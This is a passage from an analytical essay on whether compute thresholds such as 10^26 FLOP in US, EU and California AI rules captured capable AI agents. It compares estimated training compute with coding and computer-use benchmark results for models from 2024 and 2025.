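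They thought this would remain a modest problem. They expected post-training to improve step by step, but probably not to let a model "leapfrog" several generations and match others pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. Some methods also worked better on larger models, which would preserve the ranking by size. The forecast concerns ranking, so it could hold even if every model in the ranking, including those well below 10^26 FLOP, became a capable agent. The ranking is enough for a regulator who wants to examine the few strongest models, but not for one who wants to stop a particular ability from appearing.

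### Objections from the time

Some critics rejected compute as a measure of risk. The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that thresholds would quickly become obsolete, an objection that Heim and Koessler report and answer. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* pointed out that a model's performance also depends on its data quality, its design and the work done after training, while its risk depends on where people use it. Cohere also noted that it was unclear how to count the operations. The company develops language models, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome, but its objection about data and post-training applies especially to coding agents.

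Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists raised a different worry, telling Henshall that a threshold might push companies to match the performance of larger models while staying under the line, especially if reporting put trade secrets at risk. Heim and Koessler reply that compute is hard to cut because, for a given design and training method, a smaller run produces a weaker model, so a company that avoids the rule this way also ends up with a less dangerous model. That holds when methods are fixed, but companies keep changing theirs. A developer near the line could spend its effort on better data or more reinforcement learning, depending on what the rule counted. Heim and Koessler regard such gains as ordinary progress rather than evasion, but either way the regulator faces a more capable model below the threshold.

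Venture capitalist Ben Horowitz criticized the number itself on a podcast in the summer of 2024, asking what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size, according to KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*. This is a weak objection to a reporting rule but a serious one to a cap. Hammond liked the threshold for much the same reason. He called it "the light-touch approach" in a comment collected in *reactions to the executive order*, because it would single out the few companies working towards the most advanced AI and leave everyone else alone.

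### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. AGORA's unofficial copy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), reuses the order's 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" and its 10^20 figure for clusters. The bill added a cost condition, so a "covered model" had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. Developers would make their own reasonable assessment of this cost.

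The second condition, a training cost above $100 million, made a difference only if compute was cheap enough. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, a 10^26 run costs about $140 million, so any model over the compute threshold would also meet the cost condition. Heim and Koessler, with more optimistic assumptions, put the cost of such a run at $70 million. At that price, $100 million would pay for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and the bill would not cover a model trained with between 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^26.

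The cost condition would also have mattered more each year. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. After one doubling, $100 million would buy between 1.4 × 10^26 and 2.9 × 10^26 operations, depending on which starting price is right. The bill's effective compute threshold would therefore have risen while better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given ability. Inflation adjustments starting in 2026 would have raised it slightly further.

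Under the rule for fine-tuned models, someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would create a new covered model and take on the duties of a developer. An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, had the same compute figure without the $10 million condition. The condition made little difference at first, because 3 × 10^25 operations cost between $21 million and $42 million at the prices above. The more important limit was that the starting model had to be covered already, so the clause would not apply if a company used 4 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model trained with 5 × 10^25.

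For models above the threshold, the bill was much stricter than the executive order. Before training, a developer would have to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and from 2026 it would need an annual independent audit.

The drafters had agents in mind when they defined critical harm. The definition included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. An earlier draft, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, already listed $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously. The bill also extended to copies of a covered model combined with other software, such as an agent's scaffold. A model below the compute threshold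 could perform equally well in the same scaffold without triggering the bill's duties.

| Rule | Compute line | Other condition | Effect above the line | GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | None in the interim rule | Reports to the government | Below |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Developer may rebut the presumption | Notification, testing and risk mitigation | Above |
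| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown capability and audits | Below |

### The veto

The California legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to a framework based on the cost and size of a model. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, and that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and imposed strict standards on even basic functions if a large system performed them.

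Newsom's veto message gives no compute figure and names no dangerous small model, so its warning about such models is a prediction rather than a finding. The warning was also an odd reason to reject the bill outright, because it supports a lower threshold, or a capability test for models of any size, at least as well as it supports having no law. Newsom did say that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that safety protocols "must be adopted". He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

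From 2027, the bill would have let a state agency set a new compute figure, which partly answers Newsom's complaint that the rules needed to keep pace with the technology. However, the agency could not have removed the $100 million condition, and on this point the bill's text supports his objection. Even if the agency had cut the compute figure to 10^25, a model that cost $50 million to train would have stayed outside the law, however dangerous it was. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would have cost about $53 million at prices where a 10^26 run costs $140 million.

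## The first working agents, 2024

A little over three weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the AI company Anthropic released a model that could operate a desktop computer. Training it probably took about a third of the compute at which the bill's duties would have begun to apply. Coding agents had been improving since the spring, at first because of changes to the software around the models rather than new training runs.

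### GPT-4 inside better software

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) at Princeton University built SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software. They ran it mainly with a version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI had released in November 2023, about a week after Biden signed the executive order.

In the baseline, the model had no tools. A search program picked the files that looked most relevant to the bug report, and the model wrote its repair in one attempt without running any code. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the 2,294 problems in the full SWE-bench set this way. With SWE-agent, the same model solved 12.47%, or 286 problems, more than nine times as many, with no extra training.

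On a subset of 300 problems, the baseline solved 2.67%. The model solved 11.0% when it could work in a loop with an ordinary Linux command line, and SWE-agent's special commands raised that to 18.0%. Slightly more than half of the improvement therefore came from letting the model act, see the result and act again.

The special commands made up for weaknesses of the ordinary command line, which can return thousands of irrelevant lines and doesn't confirm when an edit goes through. SWE-agent's search command returned at most 50 matches and prompted the model to narrow its query if there were more. Its file viewer displayed 100 lines at a time. An edit command replaced a chosen range of lines and displayed the result, and a linter (a program that checks code for errors) rejected any edit that would break the file. Without the linter the score fell from 18.0% to 15.0%, and without the edit command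 it fell to 10.3%. A search command that showed matches one at a time lowered the score to 12.0%, below the 15.7% the model scored with no search command, because the model tended to page through every match until its budget ran out.

Even with these tools, the agent failed on seven out of eight problems. Yang and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, sort 248 failed runs by cause, and its labels matched their own in 87% of a hand-checked sample. In about half of the failures, the repair was wrong or too narrow. In another 23%, the agent got stuck in repeated failed edits. Each problem had a spending limit of $4, but successful runs took a median of 12 steps and $1.21, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21 steps and $2.52. The researchers therefore doubted that a larger budget would help much.

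Epoch AI estimates from their benchmark scores that GPT-4 Turbo was trained with 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP and Claude 3 Opus with 1.6 × 10^25, both well below 10^26. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, solved 10.46% of the full set in the same scaffold.

### GPT-4o and the desktop

OpenAI released GPT-4o, which handles both text and images, on 13 May 2024. Epoch AI's imputed estimate of its training compute is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have to be more than 2.6 times too low for the model to exceed 10^26. The method's average error is a factor of 2.2, and no cost figure or leak supports the estimate, so GPT-4o was probably trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, though this is uncertain.

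GPT-4o was poor at operating a computer. Xie and colleagues allowed each agent 15 steps per OSWorld task and gave it only its three most recent observations and actions. GPT-4o completed 5.03% of the tasks from screenshots alone. It completed 11.36% when given an accessibility tree instead, a text list of the buttons, menus and other items on the screen with their positions. The older GPT-4, which worked from text alone, scored 12.24% with the same list. The difference is about three tasks out of 369, too small to show which model was better, but GPT-4o did not visibly benefit from its higher estimated training compute.

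Thirty of the 369 tasks are impossible, and an agent gets full credit for declaring them so. A program that declared every task impossible without looking at the screen would therefore score 8.1%, higher than the 5.03% agent score. The agents in these tests often clicked in the wrong place or repeated the same action, and they coped badly when an unexpected window opened. The students who tried the same tasks took a median of 112 seconds per task.

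### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, on 20 June 2024. It ran at twice the speed of Claude 3 Opus, and Anthropic recommended it for jobs that involve many steps. In Anthropic's internal coding evaluation, a model must fix a bug or add a feature, and its final code must pass every test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus.

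Outsiders cannot rerun an internal test, but that October Anthropic published SWE-bench Verified scores for the same two models, 33.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 22.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The Opus score was about twice what Yang and colleagues had measured for the same model, using a different scaffold and the full, noisier set of problems. The rise from SWE-agent's 12.47% to 33.4% therefore exaggerates how much the models themselves improved in those months.

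Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* page ranks the model first of the 60 it tracked at the time of release. It estimates the training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the figure for Claude 3 Opus. Epoch AI inferred both figures from test scores, so it would be partly circular to credit the model's better coding to the extra compute.

### Computer use in public beta

Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October. The new version kept the name, price and speed of the June model, but its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33.4% to 49.0%. Anthropic claimed that this beat every other publicly available model, including OpenAI's o1-preview. The best entry on the benchmark's public leaderboard that day scored 45.2%.

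The upgraded model could also use a computer, which Anthropic offered to developers as a public beta. Simon Willison, a software developer who examined the feature on the day of its release, noted in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024) that customers had to provide the computer themselves. Their software sent Claude screenshots, and Claude replied with the next action. Anthropic called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and warned that the model had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming. It advised developers to start with low-risk tasks.

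According to Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the model completed 14.9% of OSWorld tasks from screenshots within the usual 15 steps (95% confidence interval 11.3–18.5%). The next-best system had scored 7.8%. The score rose to 22.0% when Anthropic allowed 50 steps and improved the instructions, but because both changed at once, the effect of the extra steps alone is unknown.

With 50 steps, the model completed 41% of tasks in professional programs (a code editor and an image editor), 18% of office tasks and 11% of tasks that involved several applications. People completed between 70% and 75% in every category. The model's score on basic operating-system tasks fell from 54% to 42% with the longer limit, but that category has only about 24 tasks, so the drop is three tasks.

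The gain in coding probably did not come from a much larger training run. Both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet have a knowledge cutoff of April 2024, which suggests that Anthropic kept the pre-trained model and did more post-training. Anthropic did not say this explicitly, though it linked the newer version's stronger results in its safety tests to better training and better elicitation (ways of drawing out what a model can do). The upgrade added 15.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, more than the 11.2 points between Claude 3 Opus and the June model.

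Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model that Anthropic announced the same day, fixed 40.6% of the benchmark's bugs, more than the June version of Sonnet. Anthropic said this also beat many agents that used GPT-4o. Haiku is not on Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, so it was probably trained with less.

Executive Order 14110 was still in force in October 2024, but if the estimates are right, none of these models was large enough to trigger its reporting requirement. The US and UK AI safety institutes both tested the upgraded Sonnet before its release. Anthropic judged that computer use might make hacking easier for novices but would let attackers do little that they could not already do with existing tools.

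### What Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost

The best evidence about Sonnet's compute came in January 2025, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the model cost "a few $10M's to train." He declined to give an exact number but added that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model in any part of its training. Willison said he had not seen either detail before.

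At the prices used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so $20 million to $50 million would pay for 1.4 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The top of that range happens to equal Epoch AI's imputed figure. If Amodei was counting amortised cost, the same money would pay for roughly twice as much compute, up to about 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

A 10^26 FLOP training run for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost about $42 million if Anthropic paid the equivalent of $1.50 per H100-hour, kept its chips at 50% utilisation, and Amodei's "few tens of millions" meant amortised cost. Each assumption is possible, but all three together are unlikely, and the benchmark scores suggest a much lower figure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is therefore more clearly below the threshold than GPT-4o, although their imputed estimates are nearly the same.

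Amodei was responding to a rumour when he made his remark about larger models. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* describes speculation that Anthropic had trained Sonnet on synthetic data from a bigger, unreleased model called Opus 3.5. If that had been true, and the bigger model had taken 2 × 10^26 FLOP, Sonnet's own training run would still have been below the threshold, at about 3.6 × 10^25. But a compute cap at 10^26 would have prevented the bigger model, and therefore Sonnet, at least in that form. If Amodei is right, a developer under such a cap could have trained Sonnet in the same way, so it belongs in a count of agents that the cap would not have stopped.

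Amodei's statement is the only evidence on this point, and he had a reason to give a low cost. His essay argues that the Chinese company DeepSeek had not made models dramatically cheaper than American ones, and a low cost for Sonnet strengthens that argument. His denial also covers only larger models that played a part in Sonnet. He wrote that AI companies sometimes train larger models that are not yet ready to release, so Anthropic may well have had one that was not used for Sonnet.

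Amodei also dated Sonnet's training to between nine and twelve months earlier, roughly February to April 2024. Those dates fit the June model but leave out any post-training for the October version. That upgrade would have needed another 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, costing about $90 million at the same prices, to raise the total from 3.6 × 10^25 to 10^26. Amodei wrote in the same essay that spending on reinforcement learning was still small at every company, so an upgrade on that scale is very unlikely.

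### o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024 and the full model in December. Anthropic left o1 out of the comparison tables in its October model card because o1 used extra computing time on each answer. Anthropic did say that its own model, which scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, beat o1-preview on that benchmark.

o1 has no imputed compute figure because it is a reasoning model, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. Epoch AI has assumed that reinforcement learning added at most 30% to the compute of early reasoning models. If OpenAI used GPT-4o and reinforcement learning added the full 30%, the total would be about 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Amodei wrote in his essay that $1 million of reinforcement learning was then enough for huge gains, which suggests a much smaller addition. At the prices above,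 $1 million buys about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of GPT-4o's estimated compute.

At the full 30%, though, o1 would pass 10^26 FLOP if GPT-4o had used only twice the estimated compute, which is within the method's ordinary error. OpenAI may also have started from a larger model that it never released. The evidence suggests that o1 used less than 10^26 FLOP, but it is too weak to include o1 in a firm count. The omission matters because Epoch AI reports that o1 led its general index of model capability for a little over three months, longer than any other model except GPT-4.

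### How well they worked

| Model | Released | Published result | Failure rate | Training compute (FLOP) | Evidence for compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent | Nov 2023 (scaffold 2024) | 12.5% of full SWE-bench | 87.5% | 2.2 × 10^25 | Imputed |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5.0% of OSWorld, screenshots only | 95.0% | 3.8 × 10^25 | Imputed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 33.4% of SWE-bench Verified | 66.6% | 3.6 × 10^25 | Imputed, plus cost remark |
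| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Oct 2024 | 49.0% of SWE-bench Verified | 51.0% | 3.6 × 10^25, plus unknown post-training | Imputed, plus cost remark |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Oct 2024 | 14.9% of OSWorld, 15 steps | 85.1% | As above | As above |
| o1-preview | Sept 2024 | Below 49.0% of SWE-bench Verified | Above 51.0% | No usable estimate | None |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the clearest case of a working agent among these models. Anthropic promoted the June version for multi-step tasks and later published its SWE-bench Verified score. It also promoted the October version for computer use. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were general models that outside researchers turned into agents, so they count as working agents only under a looser definition.

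The first working agents still failed often. An agent that repairs half of the bugs it attempts can save a programmer time, because the programmer can run the project's tests and throw away bad repairs. An agent that fails 85% of short desktop tasks is much harder to use, because someone has to check each result and then usually do the task anyway. The October model was therefore a usable coding agent and an early prototype of a computer operator. Anthropic's announcement named companies that already used the model, including Replit, which was building a feature with computer use to check apps as its own agent wrote them.

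Epoch AI has since ranked the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 157th of 240 models. It scores 130 on Epoch's capability index, four points more than Claude 3 Opus. GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 models that OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 141, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 161. The index measures general ability, so it is only a rough guide to performance on agent tasks.

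The compute needed to match the 2024 agents has fallen too. Amodei guessed that the cost of a given level of ability was dropping about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model as good as the June Sonnet would have needed about 9 × 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, though his figure includes savings from better hardware, which do not reduce the operation count. At the 1.68-fold yearly rate his team estimated in 2020 for algorithms alone, it would have needed about 2.1 × 10^25.

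## Closed models of 2025 on both sides of the line

In February 2025, xAI released Grok 3, the first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump had rescinded the executive order four weeks earlier, so xAI no longer had to report the model under it. During the rest of the year, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released a series of closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private. Several were much better agents than anything from 2024. Of those with a public estimate of training compute, only Grok 4 used more than Grok 3.

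The table groups the main closed models of 2025 by what outsiders know about their training compute. The time horizons, in minutes, come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). For that note, METR remeasured some of the models on a larger set of tasks, so only horizons in the same column are comparable. A dash means METR's comparison has no figure.

| Position | Model | Released in 2025 | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Horizon, old tasks | Horizon, new tasks |
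|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably below 10^26 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | 3.4 × 10^25 | 56 | 60 |
| Probably below 10^26 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May | 5.0 × 10^25, speculative | 75 | – |
| Probably below 10^26 | GPT-5 | 7 August | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | 138 | 214 |
| Uncertain | GPT-4.5 | February | 6.4 × 10^25 from test scores, more from hardware | – | – |
| Uncertain | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | 86 | 101 |
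| Above 10^26 | Grok 3 | February | 4.6 × 10^26 | – | – |
| Above 10^26 | Grok 4 | 9 July | 5.0 × 10^26, speculative | 109 | – |
| No usable estimate | o3 | 16 April | None | 94 | 121 |
| No usable estimate | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September | None | 122 | – |
| No usable estimate | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November | None | – | – |
| No usable estimate | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | None | 289 | 320 |

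### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with an early version of Claude Code, a command-line coding agent. The model can answer immediately or reason at length first, and Anthropic trained the reasoning mode with reinforcement learning. METR measured a time horizon of 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its old tasks, about six times the 9 minutes it had found for GPT-4o.

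The evidence about Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute is better than for any other closed agent of 2025, because Anthropic commented on it. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, grouped models into generations by training compute in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the third generation, which starts at 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic then told him that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. Mollick corrected his article.

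Anthropic's statement gives no compute figure and doesn't specify whether the count covers post-training. But Mollick's overestimate flattered Anthropic, which was competing to look advanced and had little reason to correct it unless the correction was true. By then, no American rule depended on the answer either. The cost also matches what Amodei had said about Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month earlier. Epoch AI's best estimate is 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, within the range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 that it derived from the cost. The top of that range reaches the line, but Anthropic's denial makes a figure that high unlikely.

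Grok 3's estimated training compute was about 14 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet Mollick, an experienced user who tried both, found them similar on benchmarks and preferred Claude for his own work. He could not tell which model came from the much larger training run.

Anthropic probably either pre-trained a new model for Claude 3.7 Sonnet or continued pre-training an old one. According to the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the training data included public web text up to November 2024, while the knowledge cutoff of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was April 2024. If Anthropic continued from an old model, the "few tens of millions" might cover only the new work, and the full total would be somewhat higher. Adding all of the estimated compute for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the 3.4 × 10^25 would still give only 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

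### Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5

The evidence for the other two models in the first group is much weaker. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, the successor to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the same day as the larger Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI estimates Sonnet 4's training compute at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about 1.4 times the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the reasoning that Anthropic may have scaled it up from that model. No public evidence confirms that multiple. Anthropic's remark to Mollick about much bigger future models suggests a higher figure, although it may have referred to Opus. If Sonnet 4 used twice the estimated compute, it would be at the 10^26 line.

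Sonnet 4 easily qualifies as a working agent. It had a 75-minute time horizon on METR's old tasks and solved about 61% of the problems when Epoch AI (2025) ran it on SWE-bench Verified with Epoch's own scaffold.

GPT-5 was the strongest agent of 2025 with a compute estimate. METR put its time horizon at 138 minutes on the old tasks and 214 minutes on the new ones, and the 55% difference comes entirely from the change in tasks. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP but labels the figure speculative. Taken literally, that label allows anything from 2.2 × 10^24 to 2.0 × 10^27 FLOP. More realistically, the estimate could be 1.5 times too low, which would put GPT-5 at about 10^26 FLOP. Errors of that size are common even with much better evidence.

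Epoch AI also argues that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, but GPT-4.5 may have used well over 10^26 FLOP, so GPT-5 could still have exceeded that threshold. The case for placing GPT-5 below it therefore depends on Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute. That is the best public estimate and it is reasonable to use, but it only supports saying that GPT-5, the leading agent of August 2025, probably used less than 10^26 FLOP.

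### GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4

For GPT-4.5 the hardware points to far more compute than the 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP imputed from its test scores. Epoch AI thinks that the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September, and part of its evidence for the size of the cluster is satellite imagery of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. The middle of its ranges for chips and days, on a logarithmic scale, is about 63,000 H100s running for 122 days:

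63,000 × 122 × 86,400 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP

Here 0.4 is an assumed utilisation of 40%.

Other evidence supports the larger figure. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the model needed more compute than any one cluster could supply, so OpenAI trained it across several. If Epoch AI's chip count covers only the Arizona site, it may be too low. OpenAI also charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, against $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Prices include a profit margin and are only indirect evidence about training, but a model that costs 10 to 15 times as much to use is probably much larger. Since an inefficient run lowers the test scores but not the chip count, GPT-4.5 was probably above the line, though OpenAI has not confirmed it.

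Claude Opus 4 is harder to place. Epoch AI gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, and the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is exactly 10^26:

√(5 × 10^25 × 2 × 10^26) = 10^26

The listed best estimate for Opus 4 is somewhat higher, at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. It is based on Opus 4 being larger than Sonnet and possibly matching the scale of GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which Epoch AI calls the next generation. No leak, cost figure or hardware count supports this estimate, and Epoch AI leaves the compute of Opus 4 blank in its separate table of capability scores. On this evidence, Opus 4 is only slightly more likely than not to have exceeded the 2023 reporting threshold.

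### Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI is the only company whose 2025 models sit clearly above the line. The Grok 3 estimate, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, draws on the training time, the available hardware and public statements by xAI and Musk, and Epoch AI rates it as high-precision. It is 22 times the estimate for GPT-4. The true figure would have to be less than a quarter of the estimate for Grok 3 to drop below 10^26.

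Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is similar, at 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, but is labelled speculative. Epoch AI separately puts the training cost at around $500 million. That would buy 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, or 1.8 × 10^26 at $3 and 30%, still above 10^26. This is only a modest check, since Epoch AI may have calculated the cost from the compute. Transformer reports suggestions that xAI had completed a larger run, of 10^27 FLOP, but calls the claim dubious.

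METR's comparison includes a time horizon for Grok 4 but not for Grok 3, so Grok 4 is the only model definitely above 10^26 FLOP whose performance on long software tasks can be compared with that of smaller models. Mollick thought Grok 3 was harder for amateurs to use for coding than Claude.

### Models without a usable estimate

Epoch AI lists OpenAI's reasoning model o3 without a compute figure, but indirect remarks suggest that it was below 10^26 FLOP. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that the o3 preview announced in December 2024 started from GPT-4o and added between 1% and 30% to its compute. If GPT-4o took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range, a 30% increase would bring the total to 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

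A note in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of leading models that used less than three times the compute of GPT-4, which would be less than 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The threefold figure is rough. The same note counts Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as above it, although Epoch AI's own estimate for Behemoth, 5.2 × 10^25, is only 2.5 times GPT-4's. Mollick, writing before OpenAI released o3, guessed that it belonged to his third generation, above 10^26. Epoch AI's view is better supported, but the assumption about GPT-4o is a guess, and there is no firmer public evidence.

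Even less is known about the training compute of the strong agents released in autumn 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified in Epoch AI's scaffold, which was then the record for that scaffold and 4 points above Sonnet 4. METR measured its time horizon at 122 minutes, but got 164 minutes when it ran the same tasks through a different software system, which shows how much the software can affect the result. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.4 on Epoch AI's capability index, above GPT-5's 150.0, but METR's January comparison does not include it.

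Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon in that comparison, 320 minutes on the new tasks, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The long tasks that determine a horizon like this have the least certain lengths, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

Two further models are probably closely related to those in the table. METR measured Claude Opus 4.1, from August, at 114 minutes on the old tasks, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, at 173. Epoch AI has no compute figure for Opus 4.1 or GPT-5.1. If the developers built them by further post-training of Opus 4 and GPT-5, each total would include the older model's compute plus an unknown addition, so even a firm estimate for GPT-5 would only set a minimum for its successors.

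As a result, the best agents at the end of 2025 have no compute estimate. There is not enough evidence to say whether the strongest agents after August of that year were trained with more or less than 10^26 FLOP.

### Did more compute make better agents?

Grok 4 and GPT-5 are the most useful pair to compare because they came out 29 days apart. Grok 4's estimated compute was about 7.6 times GPT-5's. On METR's old tasks, Grok 4's time horizon was 109 minutes (interval 48 to 235) and GPT-5's was 138 minutes (68 to 281). The intervals mostly overlap, so the figures do not show that GPT-5 was better, but Grok 4's large advantage in compute brought no visible lead. GPT-5's newer figure of 214 minutes is not a fair comparison, because it comes from new tasks on which METR never measured Grok 4.

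Part of the remaining gap is just the calendar. On the old tasks, METR found that the horizon of leading models had doubled every 109 days since 2024. Over 29 days that growth amounts to a factor of

2^(29/109) ≈ 1.2

and GPT-5's horizon was 1.27 times Grok 4's. Grok 4 also sits about where the trend from Claude Sonnet 4 would put it. Sonnet 4 had a horizon of 75 minutes, and 48 days of growth at the same rate would raise that to 102, close to the 109 that METR measured. Grok 4 performed like an ordinary leading model of July 2025, although it had used ten times the estimated compute of Sonnet 4.

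Epoch AI's capability index gives a similar result. Grok 4 and o3 both score 147.1, although OpenAI released o3 almost three months earlier. GPT-5 scores three points higher. Transformer also reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the outlet that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result." On this view, xAI lacked the training methods its competitors had developed through many smaller experiments and compensated by using more chips.

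The two Claude models of 22 May are a better test of compute alone than models from different companies, because Anthropic released both on the same day and presumably trained them with similar methods. Opus 4 had perhaps three times the compute of Sonnet 4, and its horizon was 86 minutes against 75, a 15% difference that is well within the error. If the compute estimates are right, the extra compute helped little on these tasks. But both estimates are speculative, and the true ratio could be much smaller than three.

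GPT-4.5 is the hardest case to reconcile with the expectation that larger models are better at coding. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed that OpenAI had found it worse at coding than "Claude 3.6 Sonnet", the informal name for the October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model used an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP before its extra post-training, perhaps a seventh of GPT-4.5's compute. No published test directly supports You's impression of OpenAI's internal view, but it is consistent with OpenAI's later decision to base its next flagship on a smaller training run.

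The choice of statistical model probably does not explain these results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve mostly lower the 50% horizons of recent models, and usually leave them inside the published intervals. Such a change would probably lower the horizons of GPT-5 and Grok 4 together. According to METR, the choice of tasks matters more. A test suite with fewer software tasks might favour a different model, and xAI may have used its compute on abilities that METR does not measure.

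A regulator who looked only at models above 10^26 FLOP in the summer of 2025 would have examined Grok 4 and probably missed GPT-5, which was at least as capable an agent. These cases do not show that compute is unimportant, since a company with OpenAI's methods and xAI's compute might have produced a much better agent than either did.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Until 2025, each numbered generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that it actually used about three times GPT-4's compute. In its September 2025 essay, Epoch AI says that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, and attributes the drop to a change in the gains that compute could produce.

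Most earlier models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers worked out the reinforcement-learning methods behind reasoning models. With these methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and added very little to the total. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold and keep the same performance.

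In its hypothetical example, which uses round numbers, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Better use of the same $2 million would give equal performance with $20 million of pre-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. At the price used earlier, $140 million for 10^26 FLOP, the two totals are about 1.4 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so a model of the same ability would move from above the line to far below it.

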